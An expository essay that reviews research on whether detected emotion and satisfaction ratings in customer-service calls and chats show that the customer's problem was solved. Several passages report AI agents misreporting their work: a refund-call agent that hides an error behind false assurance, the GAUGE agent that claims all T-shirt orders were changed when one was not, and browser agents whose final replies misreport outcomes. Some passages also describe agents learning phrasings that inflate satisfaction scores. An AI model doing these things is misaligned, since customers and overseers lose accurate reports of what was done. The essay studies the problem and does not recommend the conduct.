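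Choosing among eight emotions is a harder task than most companies need software to do. Confusing contempt with disgust hardly matters when the aim is to find satisfied customers, and using equal numbers of clips for each emotion gives rare emotions more weight than they have in normal speech. On development clips with a more natural mix, Feng and colleagues' system was right 57% of the time. In other ways the contest was too easy, because it left out clips whose raters couldn't agree, and the podcast audio was generally cleaner than a phone call from a busy street.

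### Why acted speech gives higher scores

Much higher figures usually come from recordings of actors. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two audio language models on 35 collections of speech recordings. After further training on each collection, one model, Qwen2-Audio, averaged a macro-F1 of 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on natural speech. It scored 91.1 on CREMA-D, in which actors read set sentences in different emotions, but below 40 on MSP-Podcast.

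Acting explains only part of this gap. *AffectDF* (2026) contrasts MSP-Podcast with ESD, whose English portion consists of ten people reading the same 350 sentences in a studio-like setting. The podcasts have far more speakers, topics and recording conditions. The labels often differ too, since acted collections mostly use the emotion the actor was trying to express, while the natural collections in *VoxEmo* use the emotion listeners perceived. An actor performing relief also wants listeners to recognize it, and a caller has no particular reason to care whether they do.

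Words also reveal more about emotion in natural speech than in acted speech. When Zhang and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen2-Audio to transcribe each clip before naming the emotion, its scores fell on 22 of the 28 acted collections and rose on six of the seven natural ones. Actors often read the same sentence in every emotion, so the transcript doesn't help identify the emotion, but pleased customers usually say that they are pleased.

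Software that gets better at hearing features of speech such as pitch and speed may not get much better at recognizing emotion. *EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Omni correctly classified pitch, speed, energy, intonation and stress only 26% to 30% of the time. Special training raised these scores to between 60% and 75%, but accuracy at naming emotions rose by less than two percentage points, to 52.6%. Reinforcement learning on the emotion task then raised it to 68.9%. The final system scored 72% to 78% on three collections of acted speech, but only about 60% on dialogue from the television comedy *Friends*.

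### Relief and satisfaction in call-centre recordings

Few collections of recorded speech label the feelings that matter most at the end of a service call. An early exception is Devillers and Vidrascu's *Real-life emotions detection with lexical and paralinguistic cues on human-human call center dialogs* (2006), which used calls to a French medical emergency centre. Two experts labelled the emotions, and the researchers tested software on relief, anger, fear and sadness. Using the words, the software identified about 78% of cases correctly, including about 90% of relief cases. Using the sound, it identified about 60% overall. Devillers and Vidrascu attributed the strong result for relief to distinctive expressions such as "thanks", but people also say "thanks" at the end of calls that brought no relief.

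Macary and colleagues introduced *AlloSat*, a collection of French service calls, in 2020. They doubted that general scales such as valence suited calls in which people want a request dealt with, so they used a single scale from frustration through neutral to satisfaction. According to a later study by Macary, Tahon and colleagues, *Acoustic and linguistic representations for speech continuous emotion recognition* (2023), the collection contains 303 real calls, 37 hours in total, to companies in fields such as energy, travel and insurance. Three annotators rated the caller continuously, with a value every quarter of a second, and the average of their ratings became the reference.

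Software predictions match this reference closely. *On the use of Self-supervised Pre-trained Acoustic and Linguistic Features* (2020) raised the CCC on AlloSat from 0.592 to 0.825 by replacing older features with learned representations. In Macary and colleagues' later study, one system that combined sound and words scored between 0.873 and 0.911, depending only on the random seed used in training. The words contributed most to the predictions.

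These scores are well above the 0.642 for valence in the podcast contest, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. AlloSat includes only calls with enough variation in pitch and enough positive or negative wording, which would exclude many flat, routine calls. It also omits the company's side of the conversation for commercial reasons. In the refund call, the annotators would have heard the caller's relief but not the false assurance that caused it. A high CCC shows that software can reproduce the annotators' impressions of a caller, but not whether the caller would have given a good rating or whether the company solved the problem.

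*Classification of Emotions and Evaluation of Customer Satisfaction from Speech* (2021) used recordings that come closer to customers' own views. In them, customers give their opinion of the service they received from call-centre staff, and the labels mark satisfaction instead of specific emotions. People who have just been asked for their opinion are likely to state it plainly, so success on these recordings might not carry over to the last seconds of an ordinary call. Callers may also express themselves differently with a voice agent than with the human workers in AlloSat.

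### Whether an expression reveals a feeling

Software could agree perfectly with human listeners and still misjudge the caller, because the listeners could be wrong. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research on whether facial movements reveal emotions. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and similar expressions can accompany different emotions.

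A feeling can be reliably inferred from an expression only if people with the feeling usually produce the expression and people without it rarely do. The review covered faces, so its findings do not show how informative voices are, but the same two requirements apply to voices. Agreement among listeners cannot show that either requirement is met, because five people may agree that a caller sounds relieved when the caller is only being polite.

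Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019). They argue that most of the disputed evidence concerns six emotions and a stereotyped face for each, so it doesn't show that expressions in general are uninformative. They think that people distinguish dozens of emotions in faces, bodies and voices, and that researchers should study these signals together with context and other behaviour. In a related study by Cowen and others, listeners could distinguish 24 kinds of emotion, including relief, in brief sounds such as sighs and laughs. Cowen later founded Hume AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

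Both sides accept that expressions carry some information and that context affects what they mean. They disagree about how much a detected expression adds to what is known about the speaker's feelings, and only a comparison with separate evidence of those feelings can settle that. For phone calls, this evidence might include what callers say in a private interview soon afterwards. Ratings by more listeners would not help, because they would again measure how the caller sounds to other people.

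### Why callers say thanks and goodbye

Conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, gives a reason to distrust the end of a call as a sign of satisfaction. In *Opening Up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks asked how two people end a conversation together when either could normally speak next. Usually one of them says something like "well" or "okay" that adds no new topic. The other can then bring up anything still unmentioned, or reply the same way to agree to finish. An exchange of goodbyes completes the closing. Because one goodbye calls for another, leaving the first unanswered would seem rude or suggest that something was wrong.

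A caller's "okay, thanks, bye" serves to end the call, whether or not the problem was solved. The agent can also prompt it by saying "you're all set, have a great day". The expected reply is thanks and a goodbye, so a caller who still has doubts has to interrupt the closing to raise them.

Stokoe, Sikveland and Symonds studied recorded calls to three doctors' surgeries in England in *Calling the GP surgery* (2016). Some receptionists who couldn't meet a patient's request offered no alternative, or moved to end the call without saying what would happen next. Patients then had to push the call forward themselves, which the researchers called "patient burden". Surgeries where this happened more often had lower scores in published patient surveys, although three surgeries are too few to establish a general relationship. A patient who doesn't push can do little except end the call, usually by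 thanking the receptionist.

Some invented figures show how politeness weakens the signal. Suppose half of all callers are relieved at the end, and 80% of relieved callers say a warm goodbye, but so do 60% of the others. The probability that a caller with a warm goodbye is relieved is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} \approx 0.57,$$

barely more than the 0.5 that applied before anyone heard the goodbye. Software that recognized every warm goodbye perfectly would still face this limit.

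### Misreading, politeness and false relief

A high score for detected satisfaction can mislead a company in several ways. The software may misread the sound and score a tired caller on a noisy line as content. It may correctly detect a warm tone but score politeness as satisfaction, as when a caller gives up and says "okay, thanks anyway." In the refund call, the software correctly detects the caller's relief, but the company is wrong to take that relief as evidence that the refund went through.

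Better emotion recognition can reduce misreading, and analyzing the whole conversation may help software tell politeness from feeling. Neither can reveal the payment error in the refund call, so a more accurate detector would only rate that call highly with greater confidence.

An inaccurate detector offers little protection either. Suppose the software correctly recognizes a share $s$ of callers who sound satisfied and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the rest. If a share $q$ of callers really sound satisfied, the detected share is

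$$d = sq + f(1-q).$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, the candid policy's score falls from 75% to 65%, and the soothing policy's falls from 88.5% to 73.1%. The gap shrinks from 13.5 percentage points to 8.1, but the soothing policy still scores higher. As long as $s$ is greater than $f$ and both are the same for the two policies, these errors make the gap harder to detect but don't reverse it.

The error rates may change once training begins. Words contributed most to the satisfaction scores on AlloSat, and an agent can influence which words callers use. If it learns to end with "does that sound good?", many callers will answer "yes, great, thanks", and a detector that relies on such words may score them as satisfied even if they don't feel or sound any better.

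## What customer ratings and tone reveal about whether the problem was solved

Customers' tone only moderately predicts how they rate the service after a contact. The ratings come from a small and fairly contented minority, often within minutes of the contact, when many customers can't yet know whether their problem was solved. They still carry information about resolution. At one airline, callers who said their problem was unsolved were more than twice as likely to call again within a day.

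### Tone and ratings in 70,450 support conversations

Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, studied 70,450 written support conversations held on an online fundraising platform between November 2025 and April 2026. A language model, GPT-5.4, processed each conversation several times with separate instructions. One pass labelled the tone of the customer's messages positive, neutral or negative, as ordinary sentiment software does. Another estimated the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5, and a third recorded whether the customer reported a specific problem. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations (5.55%), but the model had no access to those ratings.

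The satisfaction estimate correlated with those ratings at 0.47, and tone at 0.36. Only 355 of the rated conversations got a 1, 2 or 3. Negative tone identified 30% of these low ratings, and the satisfaction estimate identified 31%. Of the rated conversations that the satisfaction estimate flagged, 51% had a low rating, compared with 29% of those labeled negative in tone.

One of these customers wrote a few civil messages about a refund that wouldn't go through, thanked the agent, and then rated the conversation 1, calling the process "too convoluted". GPT-5.4 labelled the tone neutral and estimated the customer's satisfaction at 4. It gave the same label and estimate for another customer, who had paid a donation twice, couldn't get the money back, and also rated the conversation 1.

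Tone and estimated satisfaction disagreed in 44% of all conversations. Nearly all of this disagreement came from 30,715 conversations in which the tone was neutral or negative but estimated satisfaction was 4 or 5. Fewer than 1% of all conversations combined a positive tone with low estimated satisfaction. These figures suggest that a company that scored its agents by tone would mostly make the less worrying error of undervaluing good service to customers who write plainly. It would rarely give credit for a warm exchange that the model rated as a failure.

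That is somewhat reassuring about tone scores, but the count depends on the model's estimate being right. The refund customer who gave a 1 had a neutral tone and an estimate of 4, so the count treats that conversation as harmless. The tone score and the estimate are also based on the same words, so a false assurance that the customer believes would raise both.

A customer's positive tone was a poor indicator of whether they had reported a problem. GPT-5.4 found a specific problem in 20,895 conversations with a positive tone. In 43,704 conversations, 62% of the total, the customer reported a problem and the model estimated high satisfaction. People contact support because something is wrong, so these figures don't measure how many problems went unsolved. Many of the customers probably got the help they wanted.

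Potteiger works for Dimension Labs, which supplies the platform that produced the labels, so the firm gains if companies replace sentiment scores with richer ones. The conversations were text, so they leave out everything a voice adds. The standard of comparison was also a rating, and comparing satisfaction with verified success requires tasks whose outcomes researchers can check.

### Missing answers and rising ratings

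A survey average can mislead when the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines nonresponse bias as the average for the whole population minus the average for respondents. If $r$ is the response rate, $\bar y_R$ the respondents' average and $\bar y_N$ everyone else's, then

$$\bar y - \bar y_R = (1-r)(\bar y_N - \bar y_R).$$

When few people answer, $1-r$ is close to 1, so nearly all of the difference between the groups becomes error. The survey in that study appeared inside an online product and had a response rate of about 0.6%.

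Nobody can observe $\bar y_N$ directly, so researchers have estimated it from transcripts. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, also from Dimension Labs, covers 8,880 chats and phone calls at a consumer-goods company, of which customers rated 6%. GPT-4.1 put average satisfaction at 3.62 out of 5 for the rated contacts and 2.91 for the rest. With these numbers, the formula gives

$$0.94 \times (2.91 - 3.62) \approx -0.67,$$

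so respondents alone would make the service look about two-thirds of a point better than it was. The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the researchers had few dissatisfied raters against whom to check the model's low estimates.

Park, Cha and Rhim studied 166,843 live chats between Samsung customers and human staff in *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018). Only 16.2% of customers answered the survey, and about 20% of those who did were dissatisfied. A neural network trained on the rated chats predicted that 54.5% of those who didn't answer were dissatisfied.

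The network's mistakes don't obviously explain the gap. Its test scores imply it caught about 82% of dissatisfied raters and wrongly flagged about 20% of the others. With those rates, the earlier formula for an imperfect detector, $d = sq + f(1-q)$, gives a true share of about 55%, almost the same as the raw prediction. This correction assumes the same error rates on unrated chats. The network may do worse there, since its agreement with three human readers on 100 of those chats was modest (kappa of 0.296).

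Ratings can also rise over the years without better service. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) showed that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces, in data spanning more than ten years. In a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), the researchers attribute the increase to something other than greater satisfaction. Customer-service surveys may not drift in the same way, because marketplace ratings are public and can reduce a seller's sales, while CSAT answers usually stay inside the company. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that a 4 means the same thing as it did ten years ago.

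In *Biases in online reputation systems*, Sterner surveys research on fake reviews, reciprocity, social influence, selection and noise, and concludes that measures against one kind of error often make others worse.

### Repeat calls at an airline

Orellana, Magga and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating causal effects of customer satisfaction on downstream metrics*, compared callers' survey answers with what they did next. They used calls from March and April 2023 to a LATAM Airlines queue that handled flight changes for Spanish-speaking countries. A survey at the end of the call asked whether the agent had solved the issue and how satisfied the caller was, from 0 to 5. Company records showed whether the customer, or someone linked to the customer by a shared phone number, called again within 24 hours.

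Eighteen percent of callers who said their issue was solved called again, compared with 40% of those who said it wasn't. But solving the problem may not have caused this difference. Angry callers, for example, may be more likely both to say their issue wasn't solved and to call again, whatever the agent does.

To get around this, the researchers used differences between staff. LATAM sends the next caller in the queue to whichever qualified agent becomes free. Among calls that start within the same 20 minutes, it is therefore close to chance whether a caller reaches a stronger or a weaker agent. The researchers scored each agent by how often that agent's *other* callers reported a solved problem, after adjusting for the time of the call, so a caller's own mood could not affect the score. They then asked how much a better agent changed the survey answer, and how much the same agent changed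 repeat calls. The estimated effect is

$$\text{effect of resolution} = \frac{\text{change in repeat calls with a better agent}}{\text{change in reported resolution with a better agent}}.$$

Economists call the agent's score an *instrumental variable*. Having an agent whose score was 10 percentage points higher raised the chance of a "solved" answer by about 6.3 points. Based on this variation between agents, solving a problem cuts the chance of a repeat call by an estimated 65.6 percentage points. Ordinary regression, which ignores who took the call, gives an estimate of 21.7 points.

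In their introduction, Orellana and colleagues describe the two results as decreases of 68% and 21% for a change "from resolved to non-resolved". Their results table lists 65.6 and 21.7 percentage points instead, and the decrease makes sense only for a change from unresolved to resolved.

Careless or polite survey answers make an ordinary comparison less accurate, which could explain part of the difference between the two estimates. Still, the study supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The 65.6-point estimate is hard to take literally because only 40% of the callers who reported an unsolved problem called again, so the average chance of a repeat call in that group can't fall by that much. The estimate could be right if many survey answers were wrong, or if it describes a particular set of calls in which the choice of agent matters a great deal. It would be too high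 if good agents also prevent repeat calls in other ways, such as by answering a question the caller hadn't thought of yet.

A 24-hour window is also too short to catch some failures, such as a false promise of a refund, which a customer may discover only later. Orellana and colleagues tested longer windows and found that raising the satisfaction score from 0 to 5 cut the repeat-call rate by 69.5 percentage points within a day and 55.6 points within a week. Customers who discovered failures after the first day may explain some of the difference between those figures, but most of the effect lasted the week. Using the same method, they found no statistically significant effect of satisfaction on formal claims within 28 days.

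In the airline's data, about 25% of the callers who answered the survey called again within a day, against 45% of the rest. This comparison doesn't rely on a model's estimates of how callers felt. Much of the gap seems to arise before callers decide whether to respond. The summary statistics include a count of calls that apparently went through to the survey. If so, 27% of callers who reached the survey but didn't answer it called again, compared with 48% of those who never reached it. Callers who were cut off halfway would be among those who never reached it, and staff with a stake in the scores may have reasons to keep unhappy callers from the survey.

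### Customer loss at American Express

Three years before the LATAM study, Huang and Sudhir applied a similar method to a credit-card company's call centre in *The Causal Effect of Service Satisfaction on Customer Loyalty* (2021). They identified the company as American Express in a later article, *good customer service is worth much more than you think* (2022). Their main sample was about 42,000 customers who called in January 2009 and answered the survey. One extra point of satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 5, lowered the chance of losing the customer over the next 18 months by 2.3 percentage points. That is a considerable effect for a single call, since the company lost only 9% of these customers.

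The rating was nearly useless for predicting which individual customers would leave, though, explaining only 0.2% of the variation. It explained 28% of the variation in customers' willingness to recommend the company, but both questions were in the same survey, and someone in a generous mood will tend to score both high.

Average ratings for different kinds of call suggest that satisfaction depends partly on whether customers get what they ask for. Customers who called to cancel a card gave an average rating of 4.23, close to the overall average of 4.28, and 60% of their accounts closed within 18 months. They were presumably content because the agent did what they asked. Customers who wanted a different interest rate gave an average of 3.24, the lowest in the study, and their ratings were worse when no reduction followed. A refusal lowers satisfaction even if the agent handles it correctly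 and honestly.

### When the company asks, and how the contact ends

Medical research has followed satisfaction over time more closely than customer service research has. In *Predictors of patient satisfaction*, Jackson, Chamberlin and Kroenke (2001) surveyed 500 adults who visited a US walk-in clinic with a physical symptom. Immediately after the visit, patients were more satisfied if the clinician had explained the likely cause and how long the symptom would last. Two weeks and three months later, satisfaction also depended on whether the symptom had improved. Patients with unmet expectations were less satisfied at every point.

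A survey sent right after a service contact can likewise arrive before the customer knows whether the problem was solved. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, a customer whose free sample had never arrived got a case number and a promise of a reply within two working days, then rated the chat 5 before any reply came. The researchers read 83 chats in which the model's estimate and the customer's rating differed by at least two points. In 29 of them, the customer gave credit for a credible next step, a handoff or being heard, while the model rated the chat lower because the problem was unresolved.

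A satisfaction rating does not measure the outcome, even if the company waits longer to collect it. The pain research association IASP describes an analysis by Henschke and colleagues of 1,343 patients with acute low back pain. A year after their first visit, 76% were highly satisfied with their care but only 55% with their symptoms. A company therefore has to ask customers about the specific outcome, such as whether a refund arrived.

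The end of a call may also have an outsized effect on its rating. According to the *peak-end rule* in psychology, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. If the rule applied straightforwardly to service calls, an agent could easily raise its ratings with a warm goodbye.

Research on actual calls gives little support for that. Verhoef, Antonides and de Hoog (2002), in *Service Processes as a Sequence of Events*, tested the rule on telephone calls to a financial-services business. Satisfaction rose with the average quality of the events in a call and with the quality of its best moment. The ending had a negative effect, which surprised the researchers. The journal version, *Service Encounters as a Sequence of Events* (2004), again stresses average performance and positive peaks.

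*Which Moments Matter Most* (2024) reports three experiments in which consumers judged imagined service experiences. A negative incident at the end weighed disproportionately on their overall judgment, but a positive one did not. If callers react the same way, the agent that gives false assurance in the refund call benefits less from its friendly tone than from keeping the payment error out of the last minute. The honest agent has to tell the caller about the error, and if the payment fails near the end of the call, there is little time for anything better to follow.

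### What a high CSAT can show

Customers know things that company records miss, which is the best reason to keep asking for their ratings. In 23 of the 83 chats where the model's estimate differed widely from the customer's rating, the assistant sounded fluent and helpful but had not finished the task, and the model scored the chat higher than the customer did. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and kept getting general guidance instead of the name of a shop. The model estimated a 4, and the customer gave a 1. A log would record that the assistant replied each time, but only the customer could tell that none of the replies answered the question.

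Records can also be wrong about what happened outside the company. Another customer in the same study had an order marked as delivered, but what the customer wrote revealed that a large bag was missing. A check of the delivery record alone would have missed the error. The rating wouldn't have exposed it either, because the customer gave the chat a 5 after the assistant had taken down the details.

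A low rating is worth investigating, even if the cause turns out to be a policy the agent couldn't change. A high average rating shows that most of the people who answered were satisfied, given what they knew at the time, but it is very weak evidence about everyone else. If 6% of customers answer and 80% of them are satisfied, the share of all customers who are satisfied could be anywhere from 4.8% to 98.8%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but the survey alone can't narrow the range.

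Comparing two versions of an agent is easier because many of these biases affect both versions and roughly cancel. But they cancel only if similar customers answer the survey for each version and both versions leave customers equally well informed. The candid and soothing policies don't leave customers equally well informed, so comparing their CSAT scores could favour the wrong policy.

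## Tests in which the caller is satisfied and the task has failed

A company rarely has an independent record of what should have happened on a call, so it can't easily count the satisfied callers whose problems remain unsolved. Researchers can count them by inventing the customer, the problem and the company's records, so that they know the correct result in advance. In one such test with human raters, conversations that seemed satisfying failed as often as the rest. In another, people who spoke with voice models gave higher average ratings to the models that got more done. The raters in the two tests had different information about the outcome, and the first test compared single conversations while the second compared each model's average.

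### Comparing the records with the correct result

Many of these tests build on τ²-bench, a set of written customer-service tasks. The agent works for a simulated business, with a policy to follow, a database, and tools that can look up or change its records. A simulated user follows private instructions, for example to return one item and exchange another. As in Keeta's test before release, success depends on the final records. A program compares the database with the state it would be in if the agent had done everything correctly. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as a total price. The score is then

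$$r = r_{\text{records}} \times r_{\text{message}},$$

where each part is 1 or 0, so a mistake in either makes the whole task a failure.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns these tasks into phone calls. Its 278 tasks cover retail, airline and telecom service. A language model writes the caller's words, and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud with simulated phone-line compression. In the realistic version, callers have various accents, interrupt, cough, and speak from noisy places. Success still depends on the final state of the database, but a language model checks what the agent told the caller, because people can say the same fact aloud in many ways.

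In the first results, from March 2026, voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of tasks in clean audio and 26% to 38% in realistic audio, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. The researchers reviewed 91 failed calls by hand and attributed 79% to 90% of the failures to the agents. The rest may have come from the test itself.

Scores have since risen. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, October 2026) reported 192 of 278 tasks completed, or 69%, which is higher than the best of the first voice scores in either kind of audio. Jarvis is software that coordinates a fast speech model with a slower model that does the work in the background. With a different coordinator, the same two models completed only 29 tasks.

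*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice systems on banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and walking directions. The best system succeeded in 49% of runs, and the systems that handled conversation best were not the ones that completed the most tasks. A system that never acts would score almost perfectly on ignoring background speech and respectably on taking turns. However, software produces these conversation scores, and neither voice benchmark measures whether the caller was satisfied.

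### Satisfied raters and failed tasks

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction with verified success in written conversations. The three Amazon researchers wanted to test a common way of choosing between agents, in which simulated users talk to each candidate and a language model grades the transcripts. They ran 25 agent configurations (14 models, most at two randomness settings) on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-bench, which produced about 3,700 transcripts.

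Two kinds of language-model grader scored each transcript from 1 to 7. One played an ordinary shopper, saw only what the customer would have seen, and rated how the conversation felt. The other played a supervisor, who also saw the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and put policy compliance and resolution ahead of politeness.

Three people separately rated a sample of 150 transcripts, without knowing which agent had produced them or whether the task had succeeded. They were asked to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". Of the 40 conversations with an average rating of at least 5 out of 7, 23 had failed (57.5%), compared with 63 of the 110 conversations with lower ratings (57.3%). A high rating therefore didn't help predict whether the agent had done the job. The raters agreed well with one another, so careless rating doesn't explain this result.

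The raters also scored respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these tracked success much better. All five scores had correlations with success between −0.17 and 0.09. They mostly rose and fell together, so they amount to one general impression of the conversation.

In one retail conversation, a customer asked how many T-shirt options the shop had and then asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple, small, V-neck shirt in polyester. The agent confirmed his identity, listed the options and later reported, "Both modifications have been completed successfully." The customer ended the chat satisfied. The human raters gave it an average of 5.5, and both language-model graders gave it 7. But the agent had left one pending order unchanged, so the task failed.

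This differs from the refund call, in which the agent received an error message and hid it. The T-shirt agent may have overlooked an order, and its statement may have been true of the two changes it made. The customer would be equally misled, because his request covered every order and he believed the work was finished. The agent made 12 of the 13 required tool calls correctly, and the supervisor grader missed the mistake even though it could see the calls.

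The 57.5% figure is not an estimate of how often satisfied customers have unsolved problems, because the researchers chose the mix of successes and failures in the sample. A sample with fewer failures would have produced a lower figure. Sampling error alone could also put the true rate for such conversations anywhere from about 42% to 73%. The rate varied greatly by type of task, too. Among all the conversations that the shopper grader found satisfying, the task had failed in 24.1% of those about retail and 62.1% of those about airline service.

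The sample also appears to come from a set of conversations in which one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran under 12 configurations, four of them deliberately weakened. One weakened version had to stop after a few steps and never completed a task, yet its conversations got an average human rating of 4.64, higher than any of the three versions that ran with full limits and little randomness. Each of its replies looked helpful, and a reader with no stake in the outcome may not have minded that the transcript broke off, though a caller seeking a refund would notice if the conversation suddenly ended.

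The raters were not the customers and had no order to worry about or account to check afterwards. Their scores show that a reader can't tell from a pleasant transcript whether the task succeeded, and this applies directly to graders that work from transcripts. The scores are weaker evidence of what a real customer would have reported.

*GAUGE* includes some evidence from another setting, human-rated conversations with mathematics tutors. People rated 31 of these conversations at least 8 out of 10, but the final answer was wrong in 12 of them. One conversation rated 10 out of 10 was about a problem in which 11 players each pass to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out 30 passes per player, then gave the total as 165 instead of 330 and congratulated the student.

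### Why the supervisor grader ranked agents well

The supervisor grader did much better than the shopper grader, mainly because it had better evidence. Across the 3,700 conversations, 40.2% of tasks failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations that the supervisor grader rated at least 5 and 32.7% among those that the shopper grader rated at least 5, so a high rating from the shopper grader was some evidence of success, but much weaker.

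Another way to compare them is by how often each scores a randomly chosen successful conversation above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 50%. The supervisor grader got 73%. Bodhwani and colleagues report 49% for the shopper grader and 44% for the human raters, though the human figure comes from the smaller sample.

When the researchers averaged each agent's scores from the supervisor grader, the resulting ranking of the 25 agents almost exactly matched their ranking by verified success, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A grader that is often wrong about single conversations can still rank agents accurately if its mistakes are fairly random, because scores that are too high and too low largely cancel over the roughly 150 conversations each agent had.

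Averaging helped the shopper grader too. The study's results for the 25 agents give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between average shopper satisfaction and success, though much of it comes from very weak agents that did badly on both. Average satisfaction still ranked some pairs of agents in the wrong order. One version of Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and averaged 5.60 for satisfaction, while GPT-5.4 completed 77% and averaged 5.56. A company choosing between the two by satisfaction would narrowly pick the agent that solved about half as many problems. The supervisor grader gave Qwen3-32B 2.54 and GPT-5.4 5.62.

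Averaging over more conversations would not correct this kind of error, because the error is always in the same direction. An agent that regularly pleases customers without finishing the work would keep its advantage.

The supervisor grader preferred the worse agent in 27 (31%) of the 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, but in less than 1% of pairs with larger differences. Companies often choose between a current agent and a slightly changed version, so the close pairs are probably more like their actual decisions. Combining four different graders didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

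### When simulated users see what happened

A customer often learns the outcome some time after the conversation. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this changes the customer's judgment, using agents that operate a web browser for a user. A language model played 44 people, including retired users and busy managers, who each asked for a task in their own words and answered the agent's questions. Nine models attempted 74 tasks, 36 of which required an action, such as sending an email or booking a stay on a copy of a real website. A program then checked the final state of the site.

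A simulated user judged each action task twice, first from the agent's final reply and the pages it left open, then after seeing what had changed on the site. Of 800 failed action tasks, the users judged 56% done the first time and 27% the second. Their average satisfaction with these tasks fell from 3.55 to 2.39 out of 5.

In some of the 56% of failures where the user was satisfied, the user had asked the agent to prepare a draft or to let them review something before it went out, so the figure doesn't show how often agents fooled users. In one task, the original instruction was to send a freelancer a job offer, but an older user wanted to confirm a fixed price first. The agent stopped before sending the offer and the user gave it 5 out of 5, but the program recorded a failure because there was no offer on the site.

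To measure how common this was, the researchers looked at 343 failed action tasks that the same model had completed when given the original instruction. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped as the user wished. The simulated users judged 62% of these done at first, but only 7% after the second look. That fall is partly an artefact of the test, because the simulated user still had the original instruction to submit, so a correct stop looked like a failure when the site was unchanged.

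The other 205 failures are better evidence about hollow closure. Users at first judged 46% of them done, and 27% after seeing the site. The agent's final reply misreported the outcome in 75 of the 205 cases and was accurate in the other 130.

| Agent's final reply | Satisfaction at first | Judged done at first | Satisfaction after seeing the site | Judged done after seeing the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
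| Misreported the outcome | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Accurate | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

Misreporting was associated with higher satisfaction at first, as we would expect if false assurances work. But the gap was almost as large after users saw the true state of the site, when a false assurance should have lost most of its effect. The false statements therefore probably don't explain all of the initial gap. The misreported tasks may also have been closer to completion, or easier to mistake for complete.

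The opposite error also occurred. When agents fully completed a task for one of the 44 people, the user gave a score of 3 or less in 25.9% of cases. A person may dislike a correct result because it ignores a preference missing from the original instruction.

All these users were language models, and their ratings match human judgment only roughly. Two people who rated a selection of the same results gave the same score as the simulated user about 37% of the time, and came within one point nearly 80% of the time. The researchers also decide when a simulated user looks at the site, whereas a customer may not check for weeks.

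### People who spoke with the agents themselves

For *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) recruited 776 people in the United States for ten-minute spoken conversations. Each person talked with one of seven audio models and then rated it from 1 to 6. In 284 conversations, the model had to use tools in a simulated system, for example to book a flight or manage a calendar. Software measured the share of required steps the model completed.

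Across the seven models, those that completed more steps generally had more satisfied users, with a correlation of 0.87 between average progress and average satisfaction. GPT-4o-audio-preview led on both, completing 67.7% of steps and scoring 4.80 for satisfaction, while the weakest model completed 30.1% and scored 2.50. But a version of Qwen3-Omni that completed only 36.6% of steps scored 3.73, higher than GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, which completed 55.7% and scored 3.52. The smaller GPT model had frequent audio glitches and changes of voice, which may have lowered its satisfaction score.

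Unlike the readers in *GAUGE*, these people had a panel on their screen that tracked which required actions the model had completed, and they earned an extra dollar if the task succeeded. They therefore knew about failures during the conversation and had a small reason to care.

The study is the closest of these to a phone call because people spoke aloud with the system they rated. It shows that satisfaction can correlate well with success when users can see the result. Most callers have no panel showing them the result, so the correlation could be much lower on a real service line.

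### Averages and single calls

A correlation of 0.87 from seven models is uncertain because the sample is so small. The usual 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.98. More importantly, the correlation is across models, so it doesn't show how closely satisfaction and progress are related in single conversations.

To see how far apart the two can be, suppose that for any one model, a user's satisfaction had no connection at all with how much the model got done in that conversation. If we pooled the conversations from all seven models, a weak correlation would remain, because some models do better on both measures. It would be

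$$\rho_{\text{single}} = \rho_{\text{average}} \times \frac{\sigma_{\bar s}}{\sigma_s} \times \frac{\sigma_{\bar p}}{\sigma_p}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\bar s}$ is the spread of the models' average satisfaction, $\sigma_s$ is the spread of satisfaction in single conversations, and $\sigma_{\bar p}$ and $\sigma_p$ are the same for progress. The averages and standard errors that Gan and colleagues give for the tool tasks imply spreads of about 0.75 and 1.65 for satisfaction, and 13.5 and 40 percentage points for progress. The result is

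$$0.87 \times \frac{0.75}{1.65} \times \frac{13.5}{40} \approx 0.13.$$

So the strong result across models could hold even if the signal were nearly useless in single conversations. The real figure is probably higher, since people who could watch the progress panel probably took it into account. The study does report a correlation of 0.78 across single conversations of all kinds, but between overall satisfaction and the same person's rating of the model's effectiveness. Someone who wrongly believed that a task had succeeded would probably rate both highly.

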